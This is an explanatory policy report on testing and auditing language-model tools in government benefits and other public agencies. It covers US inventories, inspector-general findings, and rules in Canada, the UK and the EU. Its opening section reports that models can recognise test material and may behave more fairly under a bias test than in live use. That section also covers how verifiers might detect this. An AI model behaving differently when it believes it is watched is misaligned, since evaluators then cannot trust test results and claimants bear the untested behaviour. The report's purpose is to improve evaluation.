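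A harder problem is that a model may behave differently in a test. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell test material from ordinary use. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a test that someone seemed to be testing it. Test questions can be easy to recognize because they tend to be tidy and complete, with invented names, whereas a real claimant may write "hi its about my rent again" and attach the wrong form.

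The 2026 evidence on bias tests is less clear. Lukk suspected that the models' equal treatment was a sign of recognition, but it may show only that they detected matching text.

Recognising a test probably affects a model's bias results more than its error rate on closed claims. Recognition is unlikely to help the model find a payslip on page 40 that it would otherwise miss, so the error rate may still be fairly reliable. But developers train models to avoid unequal treatment, and a model that recognises a bias test may follow that training more consistently than it would on an ordinary claim.

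The benefits agency can reduce the problem by leaving its closed claims untidied and sending them through the interface caseworkers will use. After launch, the same senior caseworkers can mark a random sample of live recommendations by the same standard. If the tool gets 2% of the test claims wrong and 6% of the live ones, the agency knows its test was a poor guide to live performance, even if it can't tell whether the model recognised the test or the live claims were harder.

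More access would help a verifier tell those explanations apart. A verifier who can read the system prompt, the logs and any reasoning the model writes before answering can look for signs that the model treated the questions as a test. None of this requires access to the model weights. But written reasoning is only a partial guide, since a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it.

### The government's own testers

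Several government bodies have the testing skills that a benefits agency usually lacks. Officials who run USAi, GSA's shared AI platform, told GAO that they run a range of performance tests on leading models and track the results over time, partly to judge whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. They also said that high-impact uses need additional testing. USAi's results could help the benefits agency choose between two models, but the agency could not use them to check the tool it has configured.

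GSA tests models, but Hickok quotes the government as saying that it does not "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers" for the language models on USAi.

GAO describes plans for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to evaluate the security of AI systems with agencies and companies, and to develop methods that others can use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and has tested some models before release.

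Pre-release testing of this kind benefits every customer at once, and the developer can still change the model in response. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework for this stage, which would give the government early access to new models. But testers at this stage don't know the specific uses a model will be put to, such as reading payslips for a town hall.

No public body in the four jurisdictions is responsible for routinely checking whether a purchased language model works for its intended use. The testing bodies probably shouldn't check thousands of systems themselves, but they could publish a standard method for sampling cases, marking answers and reporting uncertainty, which each agency would apply to its own files. A small benefits office would find this method more useful than another benchmark score.

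### What US agencies reported

The United States has the fullest public record because agencies must publish annual inventories of their AI uses. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally rebuilt in August 2026 from OMB's consolidated data for 2025, counts 3,611 uses at 41 agencies. Agencies classified 445 of these uses as high-impact and decided that another 110, which they had presumed to be high-impact, were not.

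The table shows what agencies reported about four of the required practices for the 445 high-impact uses.

| Practice | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies therefore reported completed testing for only one high-impact use in ten. A blank entry doesn't necessarily mean that the agency failed to test, and M-25-21 doesn't require a test until a system is about to be deployed. VA reported 215 high-impact uses in this inventory, far more than any other agency, but had only 90 in operation in April 2026, so many of the blanks may be for systems not yet in use.

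Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) avoids most of this difficulty by covering only high-impact uses in operation. More than 85% of them lacked some of the required information about risk. This is strong evidence of poor reporting but weaker evidence of poor testing, because a use was counted even if only one of several fields was blank.

The inventories also predate April 3, 2026, the deadline for agencies to document that they had implemented the minimum practices. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Labor Department told reporters that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Its new inventory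 listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither replied to FedScoop nor published an update. Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services accounted for 171 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 data, or 38%.

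FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that parts of the Justice Department had told the public only that their assessments were in progress. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the department's inventory made it very hard to tell how good the tools were or "who's conducting the oversight or auditing or stress testing".

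FedScoop found only one waiver in use. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool at the department's Los Alamos laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, though, and such tools need no waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach.

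Agencies have needed waivers less because they can reclassify a system instead. The Environmental Protection Agency changed a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact in its April update, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that, of those previously flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept the equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, and the 32 included one that helps FBI field offices triage threats.

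Some of these changes may be right. Copilot can be a harmless drafting aid, and eight uses moved in the opposite direction. But in more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the output did not form "the principal basis" for a decision, in Brookings' words. Under M-25-21, the output need only be "a principal basis" for the system to be covered. If agencies are applying the narrower phrase, they are exempting systems that the memo covers.

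### What inspectors found behind the forms

Agencies supply all the information in the inventories themselves. Inspectors general, who audit a department from inside but report independently, have started to check that information against the files.

The clearest case is the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department had not identified either tool as high-impact, so the duty to test before deployment never arose. VA leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines and emphasised each user's own responsibility.

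Staff were using them for more than searching. Inspectors found that 79 of the 135 prompts employees had shared on an internal site were clinical. In a sample of clinical prompts, the most common tasks were drafting clinical notes and summarising patients' care. VA had classed Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated product with similar functions, as high-impact, which triggered testing and human oversight. Government Executive (2026) also lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" among VA's high-impact uses. VA had therefore accepted that this kind of work needed testing when a specialised product did it, but not when a doctor used a general chatbot for it.

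VA also had no way to label notes written with the help of a chat tool, so it couldn't count the errors in them. Clinicians had been relying on the chat tools for some time before VA accepted the inspectors' recommendation to evaluate whether the tools are high-impact.

Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture chose eight AI uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked how the department had classified them. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports that the technology office had not performed or documented the classification reviews. The department also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices. It relied on staff to report their own AI uses, so the inspectors could not verify that its list of 82 operational uses was complete. The department's later inventory classes 4 of 162 uses as high-impact, and the inspectors'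 findings give little reason to trust such a low figure.

The Treasury's tax inspectors reached a similar result at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in September 2026. Of the five AI uses they examined, one had documents describing the testing procedures and four had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS staff said that they had checked the quality of the data but had not made documentation a priority. That may well be true, but without documents an inspector can't tell whether a test was good, bad or never done. Five cases also can't show how common the problem is across the agency, which has hundreds of AI uses, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026).

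A low count of high-impact uses can also mean that an agency hasn't checked its uses properly. The SBA reported none in its inventory. In September, its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* describes a separate finding that the SBA had not consistently disclosed its AI uses.

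Reporting was already incomplete before the current memo. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish its individual uses, but it told GAO that it had 378 as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the office overseeing responsible use at the department faced workforce challenges.

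Agencies can lose useful test results by failing to record them. Officials at FEMA, the disaster agency, noticed that a model for assessing damage from aerial images was poor at distinguishing between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not write the finding down, according to GAO's study of AI purchases. FEMA then kept the vendor for another year, and colleagues elsewhere who use the same contract may have to rediscover the weakness.

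### Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Compliance rates are harder to calculate outside the United States. Canada's Open Government Portal lists the impact assessments that departments have published, but not the ones they should have published and didn't. To calculate the rate, someone would have to compare the portal with a full list of the automated systems in use. Compliance with peer review requirements is also hard to measure. A reader can check whether a published Level II or III assessment comes with a review, but a system wrongly scored at Level I won't appear to be missing one.

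The UK's transparency records have the same gap. In 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised departments for publishing them too slowly. Even published records can give the public little evidence about performance. An Open Rights Group investigation brought the recent failure rates for the Home Office's asylum summaries to public attention.

The EU has no compliance record yet, because the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. Its public database should eventually make some gaps in compliance easier to find, since both the provider and the public authority have to register. A researcher could look for benefits tools that a vendor has registered but no authority has. Tools that a provider has wrongly classed as low-risk would be harder to find unless the provider had registered its exemption, as the Act requires.

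### What happens to a public body that breaks the rules

M-25-21 requires agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. OMB can ask for proof of compliance during its accountability reviews, but the agency normally decides for itself whether it has complied and whether to stop. There are no fines, and OMB states in a footnote that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant can't sue to enforce the testing requirement.

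After the September report, for example, the IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its "currently deployed high-impact AI use cases" by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. As the memo is worded, the agency should have stopped using any such system that lacked an assessment in April, unless its chief AI officer had granted a waiver. The inspectors recommended that the IRS follow OMB's requirements, and it agreed.

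Complaints from outside the government may have even less effect. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation gave OMB examples of conspiratorial and inflammatory output from xAI's Grok, and argued that buying it violated the order on unbiased AI. The director of the White House science office had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no such action and was expanding the use of Grok.

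In Canada, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach of its directive with internal government discipline under the Financial Administration Act, the law on how departments manage public money. A person refused a benefit can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but has to challenge the refusal itself, not just the missing test.

The EU's sanctions are much heavier for companies than for public bodies. Once the high-risk duties apply, authorities will be able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and how much, so a benefits agency that skipped its impact assessment might face a substantial penalty in one country and none in another. Market surveillance authorities can also order a non-compliant system off the market, and for an agency that depends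 on the system, that would be worse than most fines.

The UK relies on court rulings such as *Bridges* and the equality regulator's compliance notices for enforcement. A department that fails to publish a transparency record faces difficult questions about its next digital budget.

### Whether to require outside audits

Self-reporting has worked badly enough in the United States to make a good case for mandatory outside audits. VA's chat tools, Agriculture's missing reviews and the IRS's undocumented tests all became known because someone independent asked for the files. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals in several jurisdictions, and they agreed that AI evaluations should be independent.

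The strongest objection to requiring audits of every high-impact use is the shortage of people who could do them. If an audit took two specialists four weeks, auditing all 445 high-impact uses would occupy about 75 people for a year. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026. A universal requirement would probably delay projects and create a market in cheap certificates.

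Auditors also need an agreed standard for what counts as an adequate test. Until there is one, an auditor can confirm that the benefits agency tested ten claims, but can't say that it broke a rule by testing only ten. In a separate report on privacy, GAO recommended that OMB issue guidance on best practices for evaluating and auditing AI models, according to ExecutiveGov.

Both objections are stronger against auditing everything than against auditing a sample. Under the same assumptions, auditing a random tenth of the high-impact uses each year would take about eight people. Any agency could be chosen, so all of them would have a reason to keep proper files. The sample should include some systems that agencies have classed as not high-impact, because VA's untested chat tools were in that category.

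An audit can also be small. If the benefits agency had wrongly marked 25 of its 500 results as correct, an auditor who re-marked 50 of them at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the errors. At half an hour per claim, this would take 25 hours. Re-marking wouldn't reveal whether the agency had picked easy claims, so the auditor should also draw perhaps 50 new claims from the archive and run them through the tool.

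Most of an audit consists of sending claims to the tool and checking its recommendations, which reveals no more than any customer sees. Vendors will object that audits expose trade secrets, which is a fair concern about training data, system prompts and filters, but an auditor who needs to see those can sign a confidentiality agreement. Vendors may be more worried that a poor error rate will be published. They would certainly lose sales, but it is hard to see why a public body should protect them from that.

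Who chooses the auditor matters as much as the requirement to have an audit. An auditor hired by the benefits agency or the vendor will want to be hired again next year. An inspector general or a central body such as GSA could assign auditors instead and recover the cost from the programme.

None of this will work unless the agency keeps the test claims, the tool's outputs, the marks and a record of the exact version and instructions. Storing them costs very little, but US agencies may destroy some intermediate records once they have written up the result. OMB could require agencies to keep all these records for as long as the system is in use, even if it never requires an audit.
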